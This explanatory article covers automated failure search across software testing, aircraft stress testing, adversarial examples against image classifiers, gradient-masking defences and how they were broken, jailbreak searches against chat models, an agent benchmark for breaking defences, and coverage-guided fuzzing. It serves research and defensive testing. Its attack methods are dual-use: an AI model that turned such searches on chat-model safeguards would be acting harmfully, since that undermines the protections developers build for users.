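# Automated search for exploitable failures in software, networks and learned models

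## What a search for failures consists of

An automated failure search uses one program to find inputs that make another system fail. The system may be ordinary software, a computer network, or a model that learned its behaviour from data, such as an image classifier or a chatbot. Engineers run these searches to find faults before release, and attackers run much the same searches to find a way in. All these systems accept far more inputs than anyone could try, and a mature system handles nearly all of them correctly, so the difficulty is finding the exceptions within a practical budget.

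Stated exactly, the problem starts from a target S (the system under test), an input space X (everything the searcher may vary) and an oracle O (the procedure that decides whether a run counts as a failure). The task is then to

find x in X such that O(x, S(x)) = failure.

The oracle takes both x and the output because the output alone is often not enough to identify a failure. For example, you need the picture to tell whether the label "cat" is wrong. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, formulate the same problem for software that controls physical machinery. Their x is a sequence of disturbances (such as gusts of wind), f(x) is the resulting history of states, and ψ is the safety property. The search looks for an x with f(x) ∉ ψ.

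In practice a search also needs a search objective (a number to raise or lower), an optimiser that chooses the next input based on earlier ones, and a budget of runs, time or money. The table lists typical choices for each part for four targets.

| | Image classifier | File parser | Collision-avoidance system | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input space | small changes to the pixels of a photograph | any string of bytes | wind and the movements of other aircraft, step by step | any prompt, or any ending added to a fixed prompt |
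| Oracle | label differs from the true one | crash or hang | two aircraft too close | a judge rates the reply as harmful |
| Search objective | probability of the true label (lower it) | parts of the program reached for the first time (raise it) | distance at closest approach (lower it) | probability that the reply opens with agreement (raise it) |
| Optimiser | gradient descent | evolutionary search | reinforcement learning | a language model that rewrites prompts, or gradients |
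| Budget | steps per image | hours of computing | simulated encounters | queries to the model |

### Choosing the parts

Anyone searching for failures also has to choose which system to test. A requirement that a car hit no pedestrians concerns the pedestrians as much as the car, so Corso and colleagues treat the vehicle and its surroundings as one system. Testing a chat model involves a similar choice, because a developer may put filters around the model, and an attack that works on the bare model may fail on the product.

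Choosing the input space also takes judgement, because it must be wide enough to include the failures that matter but not so wide that the search turns up failures nobody could have prevented. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, a paper on testing aircraft collision-avoidance software, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. A search with unrestricted control of that car can make it hit any vehicle, however good the driver. For a similar reason, there has to be a stated limit on the changes made to an adversarial example, which is an input altered by optimisation so that a learned model gets it wrong. A picture of a cat may no longer show a cat if every pixel is changed.

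How the searcher encodes inputs matters because most optimisers move from one candidate to a similar one. McMinn (2004), in *Search-based Software Test Data Generation*, points out that the consecutive integers 7 (0111) and 8 (1000) differ in four bits in ordinary binary. In a Gray code, another way of writing integers in binary, they become 0100 and 1100, which differ in one bit.

Building the oracle can be harder than building the search. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines the "test oracle problem" as the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour on a given input. If no program can do this, a person has to check the outputs, so a million runs are of little use. People who test file parsers usually avoid the problem by counting only crashes and hangs, which a script can detect, but this misses cases where a parser misreads a file and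 exits normally. Aviation has a more precise rule, under which a near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are simultaneously less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

There is no agreed rule for deciding whether an attack on a chat model has succeeded. In *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of attacks on generative models, Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024) found that some researchers check for stock phrases of refusal such as "I am sorry", while others ask a second language model to judge the result. A phrase check would count a page of gibberish as a success because it contains no refusal. Lin and colleagues note that larger classifiers are generally more accurate but slower. A search that uses one can therefore make fewer attempts in the same time.

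### Why a yes-or-no answer is not enough

McMinn's running example is a small program that takes three whole numbers as the sides of a triangle and reports what kind of triangle they make. Suppose each number ranges from 1 to 100 and a fault is in code that runs only when all three are equal. Of the million possible inputs, 100 have three equal sides, so random inputs reach the fault once in 10,000 tries on average.

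An oracle that returns only "failed" or "did not fail" gives the same result for the other 999,900 candidates. Optimisers work by comparing candidates and keeping the better one, but here no candidate is better than any other until one fails. Without other information, no optimiser can do better than trying candidates at random.

A searcher can replace the answer with the number |a − b| + |b − c|, which measures how far the sides are from being equal. At (30, 60, 45) it is 30 + 15 = 45. Raising the first side to 60 lowers it to 15, and raising the third to 60 lowers it to zero. Each unit step along the way lowers the number, so a searcher that changes one side at a time and keeps each improvement reaches zero after 45 steps plus a few wasted trials. Software testers call this kind of measure a branch distance, because it measures how far an input is from one that would send the program down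 the branch they want.

Corso and colleagues describe a general method of choosing a cost function c and a threshold ε such that c(x) ≥ ε exactly when the safety property holds, then minimising c. Any x with c(x) < ε is a failure. The usual cost function for collision avoidance is the distance at closest approach. Lee and colleagues write that this miss distance can greatly speed up the search, since it lets the optimiser rank two runs that both ended safely.

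There is also a mechanical way to get a cost function, if the safety property is a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. The formula then yields a number, its robustness, which is large when the run never came near a violation and negative once it has violated the rule. For the near mid-air collision it is the smallest value, over the whole encounter, of

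max(d_h − 500, d_v − 100),

where d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet. The number stays positive as long as one of the two separations is more than sufficient. It is not an ideal guide. When the aircraft are 5,000 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet apart vertically, the value is 4,500, and small changes of height leave it exactly where it was. Corso and colleagues list this as a known weakness of robustness: variables with large magnitudes can dominate it.

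If a cost function meets the recipe's condition, its value correctly indicates whether an input failed. Many objectives in use do not meet this condition. For example, attacks on chat models often raise the probability that the reply begins with words like "Sure, here is how", because a model that has started to agree tends to continue, but the model may begin this way and still write nothing harmful. Lin and colleagues call such objectives proxy goals. They narrow the search and speed it up, but the optimiser may satisfy the proxy without finding a real failure, which is a form of specification gaming.

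A search can get stuck even when its objective accurately reflects the goal. McMinn describes a program whose target statement runs only if a = b, b = c and c < 0. If the search starts at (10, 10, 10), the first two conditions already hold and only c < 0 remains. But lowering c alone breaks b = c. The search would have to lower all three numbers together, which a method that changes one variable at a time cannot do.

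### Four families of optimiser

That one-at-a-time method is a local search related to hill climbing, which moves from the current input to a better neighbour and stops when there is none. Restarting from other points helps somewhat. Most searches in current use belong to four more elaborate families, and many combine them.

Gradient descent computes how the objective would respond to a small change in each component of the input, shifts all the components slightly in the direction that improves the objective, and repeats. In a neural network, one backward pass through the arithmetic gives the slope for every pixel, so each step makes a lot of progress. This is harder with text because there is no word halfway between two words. Attacks on language models therefore use the slopes to shortlist replacement tokens (words or fragments of words), then test those directly.

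Evolutionary search keeps a population of inputs. It scores them, favours the better ones as parents, splices pairs together and makes small random changes. McMinn illustrates splicing with the triples (0, 255, 0) and (255, 0, 255). Writing each as 24 bits and swapping everything after the twelfth bit produces (0, 240, 255) and (255, 15, 0). The method needs only the scores, not their slopes. Its main setting is how strongly it favours the best inputs. If the preference is too strong, the population becomes uniform early, and if it is too weak, the search lacks direction.

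Reinforcement learning suits targets that run over time. It trains a policy, a rule that maps the current situation to the next disturbance, by rewarding disturbances that lead towards failure. Lee and colleagues give a fixed reward for a run that ends in failure and a penalty equal to the miss distance for one that ends safely. Corso and colleagues say these methods cope well with randomness in the simulator, but warn that they may need many runs and that training can be brittle.

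A language model can also act as the optimiser. It receives the goal and a record of earlier attempts, and writes new candidates. Several attacks in the survey by Lin and colleagues work this way, with one model rewriting a prompt until another complies. The candidates are readable, and the model writing them draws on what it has learned about how people persuade, disguise or rephrase. Its steps follow no formula, so it is hard to say why such a search stalls.

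Which of these methods are available depends on how much of the target the searcher can see. White-box access means full access to the internals, such as source code or a network's weights, and ordinary gradient descent requires it. With black-box access, the searcher sees only outputs, as does anyone who uses a chat model through its developer's interface. Grey-box access gives partial signals from inside, such as coverage, a record of which parts of a program ran on an input. Corso and colleagues also call a system a black box when its internals are open but too complex to reason about, so a large neural network can be a black box even to someone who has all its weights.

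### Average case, worst case and proof

Ordinary testing, if it samples inputs as they occur in use, estimates a rate. With a probability distribution over inputs, the failure probability is

P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}],

the average of a quantity that is 1 on a failing run and 0 otherwise. Worst-case search needs no distribution, because it asks only whether X contains a failure at all. The two can give very different impressions of the same program. A thousand random tests of the triangle program would miss its fault about nine times in ten, while the guided search found it in some 45 steps.

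Whether to estimate the failure rate or search for any failure at all depends on who supplies the inputs. The rate is informative for an aircraft because gusts of wind aren't chosen to defeat the autopilot. An attacker does choose his inputs, so he may use an exploitable fault every day even if random traffic would trigger it only once in a century. Lee and colleagues work on an intermediate problem, which is to find the most probable disturbance sequence that ends in failure. This discards freak cases, such as an oncoming car swerving at the last second, without requiring an estimate of the overall rate.

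All of this is falsification, the attempt to find one failing input, whereas verification is the attempt to prove that none exists. Some verification tools check every state that a mathematical model of the system can reach, and others derive the safety property as a theorem. When they succeed, the result covers inputs that nobody has tried, which sampling cannot match. Large systems are hard to verify, and Lee and colleagues observe that people who apply these methods often simplify the model or check only part of the system. The proof then applies to something simpler than the system that flies. Corso and colleagues judged in 2020 that small neural networks could be verified, but that networks with millions of parameters generally could not.

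Neither a theorem prover that finds no proof nor a falsifier that finds no failure has established whether the system is safe. But a single failing input shows that the system can fail, and if the system is deterministic, anyone can check the result by running that input again.

### Origins

Cohen, a computer scientist at Iowa State University, dates search-based software testing to work by Miller and Spooner in 1976. According to McMinn, they were the first to combine actual runs of a program with a search technique. They picked a path through the program, replaced each condition along it with a number measuring how close it was to being met, and used a numerical optimiser to increase these numbers. The idea was then mostly unused until 1990, when Korel applied it to programs without changing their control flow, working on one branch at a time.

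*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989; published in a journal in December 1990) made random testing of whole programs well known. One of the three was working from home over a telephone line during a storm when noise on the line inserted stray characters into his commands and crashed standard programs. The group wrote a generator of random characters, named it fuzz, and fed its output to 88 Unix utilities. On the six versions of Unix that they tested broadly, between 24.5 and 33.3 per cent of the utilities crashed or hung.

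The word fuzzing, meaning running a program on very many generated inputs to make it misbehave, comes from this experiment. The experiment had no search objective and no optimiser in the sense above. Its oracle was also crude. It did not check whether outputs were correct, and it counted a program as hung if it appeared to loop for ever, since no finite run can prove that a program will never stop. The experiment worked because failing inputs were plentiful. One of the bugs came from the same programming practice that had created one of the security holes used by the Internet worm. Miller, Koski and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1995 and found that reliability had noticeably improved, but failure rates were still significant.

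In 2013 researchers applied gradient methods to trained classifiers and found that changes too small for a person to notice could change the label a classifier gave an image. Searches for failures in programs, aircraft and learned models have since been developed in largely separate literatures, where researchers use different terms for the same parts of a search.

In a 2025 survey in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, Lin and colleagues attempt a common description of attacks on language models. Their "searcher" has a state space, a search goal and a search operation, by analogy with an algorithm that searches a graph. Separating these parts makes them interchangeable. For example, one published attack uses gradient-guided token replacement to make the model begin its reply with a sentence of agreement, and Lin and colleagues suggest keeping the operation but changing the goal,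 perhaps to a reply in cipher. Their scheme is coarser than the one above because it combines the oracle and the search objective under "goal" and omits the budget. It therefore gives little help in comparing an attack that needs a hundred queries with one that needs a hundred thousand.

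## Adversarial examples in learned models

Researchers have developed this kind of search most precisely for image classifiers, where a single backward pass gives the gradient (the slope for every pixel). Most experiments use three public sets of labelled images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

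### The attack as a constrained maximisation

Let x be a picture with pixel values between 0 and 1, y its true label and θ the network's weights. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that is small when the network gives y a high probability and large when it does not. Training changes θ to lower the loss. An attacker leaves θ alone and changes the picture to raise it:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

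The perturbation is δ, and the norm ‖δ‖ measures its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any colour value, while the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets every colour value in the picture change at once by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The search uses the loss as its objective and the label as its oracle. The solution counts as an adversarial example only if the network's label also changes, because a picture can have a high loss and still get the right label.

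Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker runs the picture through the network, computes the loss, and obtains its slope for each pixel from a backward pass. He then discards the sizes of the slopes, keeps their signs, and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

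x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Keeping only the signs of the gradient makes sense because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately. If the loss were linear, changing every pixel by the full amount allowed would increase it most, however small the gradient at that pixel. The method is crude, but at ε = 0.25 on MNIST it made a maxout network mislabel 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers.

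Usually the loss bends before the edge of the permitted region, so the slope at the start is a poor guide to the best point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that has left the permitted range back to its edge. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss.) Take a pixel at level 100 of 255, with ε equal to 8 levels and α to 2. Suppose the search starts from a random point inside the limit that puts this pixel at 103. If the slope stays positive, the pixel goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the slope turns negative once other pixels have changed, the pixel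 goes back down, which is impossible in a single step.

A network's loss can have many local peaks, so projected gradient descent (PGD) could miss a much higher one. Mądry and colleagues looked for such a peak by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around individual test pictures. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that an isolated higher peak might exist. They also trained networks on the examples PGD finds, a defence called adversarial training.

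### Why random noise misses what optimisation finds

The simplest case is a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attacker raises the score most by setting δᵢ to +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative. Every term of w·δ is then positive, so the score rises by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights.

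A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.0314. Each input contributes only 0.000314, but together they move the score by

150,528 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 47.

Now let a coin toss decide each sign. The contributions have the same size but mostly cancel. Their sum averages zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) grows with the square root of n:

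√150,528 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.12.

The optimised perturbation is thus 388 times as effective as random noise, although it changes no pixel by more. If the score is in log-odds and starts at 10 in favour of the right label, random noise typically leaves it near 9.9 or 10.1, while the optimised perturbation takes it to −37. Random signs would move the score by at least 1 less than once in a hundred trillion attempts. A tester who tried only random signs would probably conclude that the classifier was very stable, which is true for random noise.

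Equal weights give the attacker the largest advantage. In general, the advantage is the sum of the weights' absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, so it shrinks if a few weights dominate. With weights drawn from a bell curve, it is still about 310. The advantage also depends on the number of inputs. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, equal weights give a factor of only 28.

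Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar difference between random and adversarial perturbations when they trained networks. Their ordinary maxout network misclassified 89.4 per cent of FGSM examples. Adding a random +ε or −ε to every pixel during training reduced the error rate only to 86.2 per cent, whereas training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9 per cent.

### Rival explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train, so the sum in the last example applies to them approximately. The first guesses had instead blamed extreme nonlinearity and overfitting, which supposedly made the decision boundary so contorted that pockets of error lay next to every correct answer.

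Their best evidence for the linear view comes from increasing ε along the FGSM direction. The scores for the ten digits changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. If the errors lay in isolated pockets, the predicted label would have kept changing. The linear view also helps to explain transfer, the tendency of an example made for one network to fool another. If networks trained on the same task resemble the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes. On examples that both models got wrong, a purely linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6 per cent of the time. A radial basis function network, which is much less linear because it responds only near points it has learned, agreed with the maxout network 54.3 per cent of the time.

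*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linearity assumption directly. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions and change slope at the borders. If the linear explanation were literally true, a picture and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. The paper reports that they do not, and that the path in the FGSM direction is less linear than a path in a random direction. It treats this as a refutation, which seems somewhat too strong, because a line made of many short pieces can still climb at a fairly steady rate, and the argument from adding up small effects requires only that. Findings by Mądry and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the linear explanation. As perturbations grew, they correlated less and less with the gradient at the original picture, and some adversarial perturbations even pointed against it. Local linearity probably explains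 the ease of small attacks better than it explains all attacks.

Linearity also doesn't explain why the weights point in directions that look meaningless to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these directions carry real information about the label. They define a feature as any function f that maps an image x to a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] is positive, meaning that it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] is also positive, where δ ranges over the permitted perturbations. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will learn a faint texture that predicts "cat" as readily as it learns ears. An attacker can then alter the texture so that it indicates a different class, while leaving the ears unchanged.

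Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, say of a dog, perturbed it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". To a person, the new labels look wrong. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. With the new labels chosen at random, the network classified 63.3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test set correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent by guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained features that help to classify unaltered photographs correctly.

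The experiment has a possible leak, because a perturbation towards "cat" might add a trace of visible cat, and a separate analysis by Gabriel Goh found a small effect of this kind. A second version addressed this by making the new label depend on the old one in a fixed way, so every dog was labelled, for example, a cat. A network that learned from visible shapes would call dogs cats and fail the test, but the network trained on these labels still scored 43.7 per cent.

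Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with considerable resistance to attack, which suggests that the weakness lies partly in the data. Their account also explains why attacks transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data will learn the same fragile patterns. In their tests, transferred attacks most often fooled the architectures that learned best from the mislabelled pictures.

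They claim only that such features cause some adversarial examples. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that do not transfer and from which networks learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if fragile patterns were as useful as ordinary image content, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. The relabelling experiment does not settle this, because it tests only whether the patterns help with the original classification task.

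The two explanations are compatible. Near-linearity explains how thousands of tiny input changes add up to a large change in the output, and fragile features explain why the same perturbation often causes errors in other networks.

### Hard cases for the definition

The maximisation assumes that the altered picture still shows what the original showed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), for instance, calls x′ an adversarial example of x if the two are close and the network's label for x′ differs from the true label of x. This definition doesn't require anyone to check what x′ shows. On MNIST at ε = 0.25 this does little harm, because the digits are almost pure black and white and, according to Goodfellow and colleagues, people read the altered ones easily. At ε = 0.5 an attacker can erase a black-and-white digit by turning every pixel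 the same mid-grey, yet the formula still counts any label except the original as a failure.

Between those two values, some pictures will look like a 4 to some people and a 9 to others. These pictures have no agreed true label, so neither answer is evidence that the network made a mistake. An evaluator can keep ε small enough to avoid the problem, or can show the pictures to several people and drop those they disagree on. ImageNet has a milder form of this problem. Athalye and colleagues think it means little if a network confuses a German shepherd with a Doberman, so on ImageNet they require the attack to produce a specific wrong label chosen at random.

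Read literally, the definition just given includes an unaltered photograph that the network mislabels, with x′ equal to x and a distance of zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, exclude such cases by attacking only pictures that the network labels correctly. This rule is better, since ordinary testing already finds these errors without an optimiser. The errors still lower the usual score, robust accuracy, which is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly both before and after the attack. A network that mislabels 6 per cent of untouched pictures can therefore score 94 per cent at most.

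The norm leaves out other failures that matter. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes no difference to a viewer but may change individual values by far more than 8/255, so a search limited to 8/255 never tries it. Goodfellow and colleagues also fed 10,000 images of random noise to an MNIST network, which assigned more than 50 per cent confidence to a single digit for 98.35 per cent of them. These are plainly errors, but there is no original picture from which to measure the noise's distance.

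### How weak attacks misled the field

Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the network. If the attack is poor, the score is too high, and readers can't tell this from the score alone. Many researchers proposed defences, tested them with PGD and reported good results. Athalye and colleagues found that many of these defences relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they worked by making the gradient less useful to the attack.

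Suppose a defence rounds every colour to one of a few levels before the classifier sees the picture. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to move in, though the adversarial examples may all still exist. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients "shattered". They get past this kind of defence with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which here means applying the rounding on the forward pass but ignoring it on the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but it is usually good enough over many steps because the rounded picture resembles the original.

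Other defences transform the picture at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw is unreliable for the next. The attacker can counter this by averaging the gradient over many draws. Still others clean the picture by running a network in a long loop, and a gradient passed back through so many stages shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. The attacker can then reformulate the search to cover only pictures the loop would leave unchanged.

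Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. They took all nine that claimed, without a mathematical proof, to withstand white-box attacks, which assume more access than many real attackers have. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0 and 9 per cent, and one partially, reducing it to 55 per cent. They tested these defences without the adversarial training that some of the papers had added. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 46 per cent they had reported.

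Simple checks would have exposed many of these problems. If any of them fails, the attack is probably faulty. A many-step attack should beat a one-step attack, and an attack with access to the gradient should beat one without it. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples where PGD finds none. Raising ε should raise the success rate, which should reach 100 per cent when ε has no limit, since the attacker can then replace the entire picture.

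### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Checks like these work only when researchers run them properly, and Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines overestimated how robust their defences were. They wanted a standard test with nothing to tune, and began by looking for faults in PGD itself.

One fault of projected gradient descent (PGD) is its fixed step size. Auto-PGD starts with large steps and checks progress at set intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the objective, or if the best value has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best point found so far.

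The usual loss, called cross-entropy, causes a subtler problem. Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 10, 8 and 5. The probability of the top class is about 0.88, and the gradient is proportional to the remaining 0.12. Multiply all the scores by 1,000 and the network makes exactly the same decisions, but the top probability rounds to 1 in the computer's arithmetic and the gradient becomes zero. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradients had vanished at almost every pixel for this reason, and simply dividing its scores by a constant made PGD work much better. Their alternative objective, for a correctly labelled picture, is

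−(top score − second score) / (top score − third score).

It equals −0.4 in the example both before and after the multiplication, because the factor of 1,000 cancels.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD on a version of their new objective aimed at specific wrong labels, the existing white-box attack FAB, and the black-box Square Attack. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Because Square Attack uses no gradients, a defence cannot pass merely by having useless ones. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported in all but two cases, and the drop was more than 10 per cent for 13 models. They recommended it as a minimum test rather than a final one.

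RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack and replaces a result when someone finds a stronger attack. In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 leader at ε = 8/255 was a very large adversarially trained network that had used 300 million extra synthetic images. Its accuracy was 93.68 per cent on unmodified images and 73.71 per cent under attack. An ordinary network on the same list falls from 94.78 per cent to zero. The network by Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04 per cent under attack, only slightly below their original figure, so the gain of nearly 30 points since then looks real. The ten highest entries all date from 2024 or earlier, which may mean that progress has slowed or that fewer people are submitting.

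AutoAttack is only a minimum test, as the second-place entry, MeanSparse, illustrates. MeanSparse adds an operation to the leading network, which appears to raise robust accuracy to 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack. Under an adaptive attack, Auto-PGD with the backward-pass substitution of Athalye and colleagues, its robust accuracy is 73.10 per cent, lower than that of the same network without the operation. Another entry's robust accuracy fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent when evaluators added examples transferred from a different model.

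Results on harder image datasets are mixed. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the leading model listed by RobustBench in April 2026 had a robust accuracy of 42.66 per cent. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. Robust models are also still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that recent models have narrowed this gap but that it remains substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

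### Language-model agents as attackers

Breaking a new kind of defence has usually taken an expert who could read the code and work out why the gradient was misleading. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Their benchmark, AutoAdvExBench, tests whether an agent, a language model that can run code and react to the results, can break defences without an expert.

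The AutoAdvExBench benchmark contains 75 implementations of defences against adversarial examples. Fifty-one come from code released with research papers or from other people's reimplementations, and 24 are known defences rewritten for a self-study course to be easy to analyse. The agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how much it may change each one, and has to return 1,000 altered pictures. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals. That is a looser standard than a complete break, and Carlini and colleagues warn that a success is not conclusive evidence against the method, because some of their implementations are simplified or poorly tuned.

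General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that got each defence running, made it differentiable, tried FGSM, and extended that to PGD. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke 18 of the 24 exercises but far fewer of the real defences (the paper gives both 6 and 9 out of 51). With the successor model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 11 of the 51 real defences but only 13 of the exercises. Anthropic had released both models by early 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. The difference between tidy exercises and real code is the more useful finding, since many security benchmarks consist of exercises.

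Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. FGSM then worked on 13 and PGD on 11. The remaining obstacle in the last stage was obfuscated gradients. The agent never found the right fix for them, although Athalye and colleagues had published several seven years earlier. Putting a paper that had already broken the defence into the model's context did not significantly improve its success rate. Some other obstacles were unrelated to robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that this version does not have.

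## Coverage-guided fuzzing of software

The most widely used bug-finding tools do a form of grey-box search guided by code coverage. They run a program on altered inputs and keep any input that makes it execute code no earlier input had reached. They rely on coverage for feedback because a program that parses files has no gradient to follow. Changing one byte may send the program down a different branch or make no difference, and neither result shows which byte to change next.

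Michal Zalewski, then at Google, released the best-known of these tools, AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), in November 2013. AFL++ branched off from it in 2017 and has added many improvements, but still works in much the same way.

### The fuzzing loop

The tester first compiles the program with a special compiler, which instruments it by adding instructions that record which code runs. The tester also supplies a few sample inputs, known as seeds. The tool then repeats a short loop, which Ding and Le Goues, in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, write out as an algorithm:

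1. Pick an input from the pool, which at first holds only the seeds.
2. Mutate it, for example by flipping a bit.
3. Run the instrumented program on the mutant.
4. If the program crashes or hangs, save the mutant and report the error.
5. If it ends normally and the mutant reached new coverage, add the mutant to the pool.

Coverage-guided fuzzing is a simple form of evolutionary search. The branch distance in McMinn's triangle program measured how close an input was to the fault, but coverage does not. The fuzzer instead favors inputs that run new code, on the assumption that a program has more chances to fail when more of its code runs.

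AFL++ has no description of the input format, so its mutations are generic. It flips one to four bits or bytes at a time, adds or subtracts integers between 1 and 35, and writes values such as −1, 127 and 32,767 into the input. Several of these values are at the limits of what one or two bytes can hold, where arithmetic tends to overflow. Later stages make several changes at random places, duplicate or delete bytes, and combine one input with another.

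To recognise new coverage, the tool needs a compact record of each run. It divides the program into basic blocks, which are stretches of code that always run from start to finish, and counts the transitions between them, known as edges. *Coverage Guided Fuzz Testing with AFL++* (2026), a textbook chapter, gives the example of a run that passes through blocks A, B, C, A, B, C, A, B, C, D, E. The edge map for this run is

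A→B: 3, B→C: 3, C→A: 2, C→D: 1, D→E: 1.

The map stays the same size however long the program runs, but it doesn't record the order in which edges were taken. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes this problem in a program that passes data through a series of plugins, each of which changes shared variables. Running the plugins in a different order can leave the program in a different state even though the map records the same edges. AFL++ has an option that records each edge together with the locations just before it, which distinguishes more of these cases but fills many more map entries.

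### A four-byte password

Suppose a program runs faulty code only if the input starts with four particular bytes. Each byte has 256 possible values, so random guessing needs 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, trials on average. At 1,000 runs a second, that takes about 50 days.

Now suppose the program checks the bytes one at a time and stops at the first wrong one. Each correct byte then takes the program across a new edge. The fuzzer starts with four wrong bytes, and each mutation sets one randomly chosen byte of the four to a random value. It corrects the first byte with probability 1/4 × 1/256 = 1/1,024, which takes 1,024 trials on average. The fuzzer keeps that mutant because it reached new coverage, and goes on to mutate it. Each of the other three bytes also takes 1,024 trials, so the total is

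4 × 4 × 256 = 4,096,

or about four seconds. For a password of n bytes, the cost is 256n² trials instead of 256ⁿ. Eight bytes would take the fuzzer 16,384 trials, while blind guessing at the same speed would take over 500 million years.

The expected total is 4,096 trials only if the fuzzer always mutates its newest input. If it picks at random from the pool, it wastes many trials on older inputs, which can no longer reach anything new with a single change. The pool holds one input at first, then two, three and four, so the expected total rises to 1,024 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 10,240. A real pool may hold thousands of inputs, which makes the choice among them matter much more.

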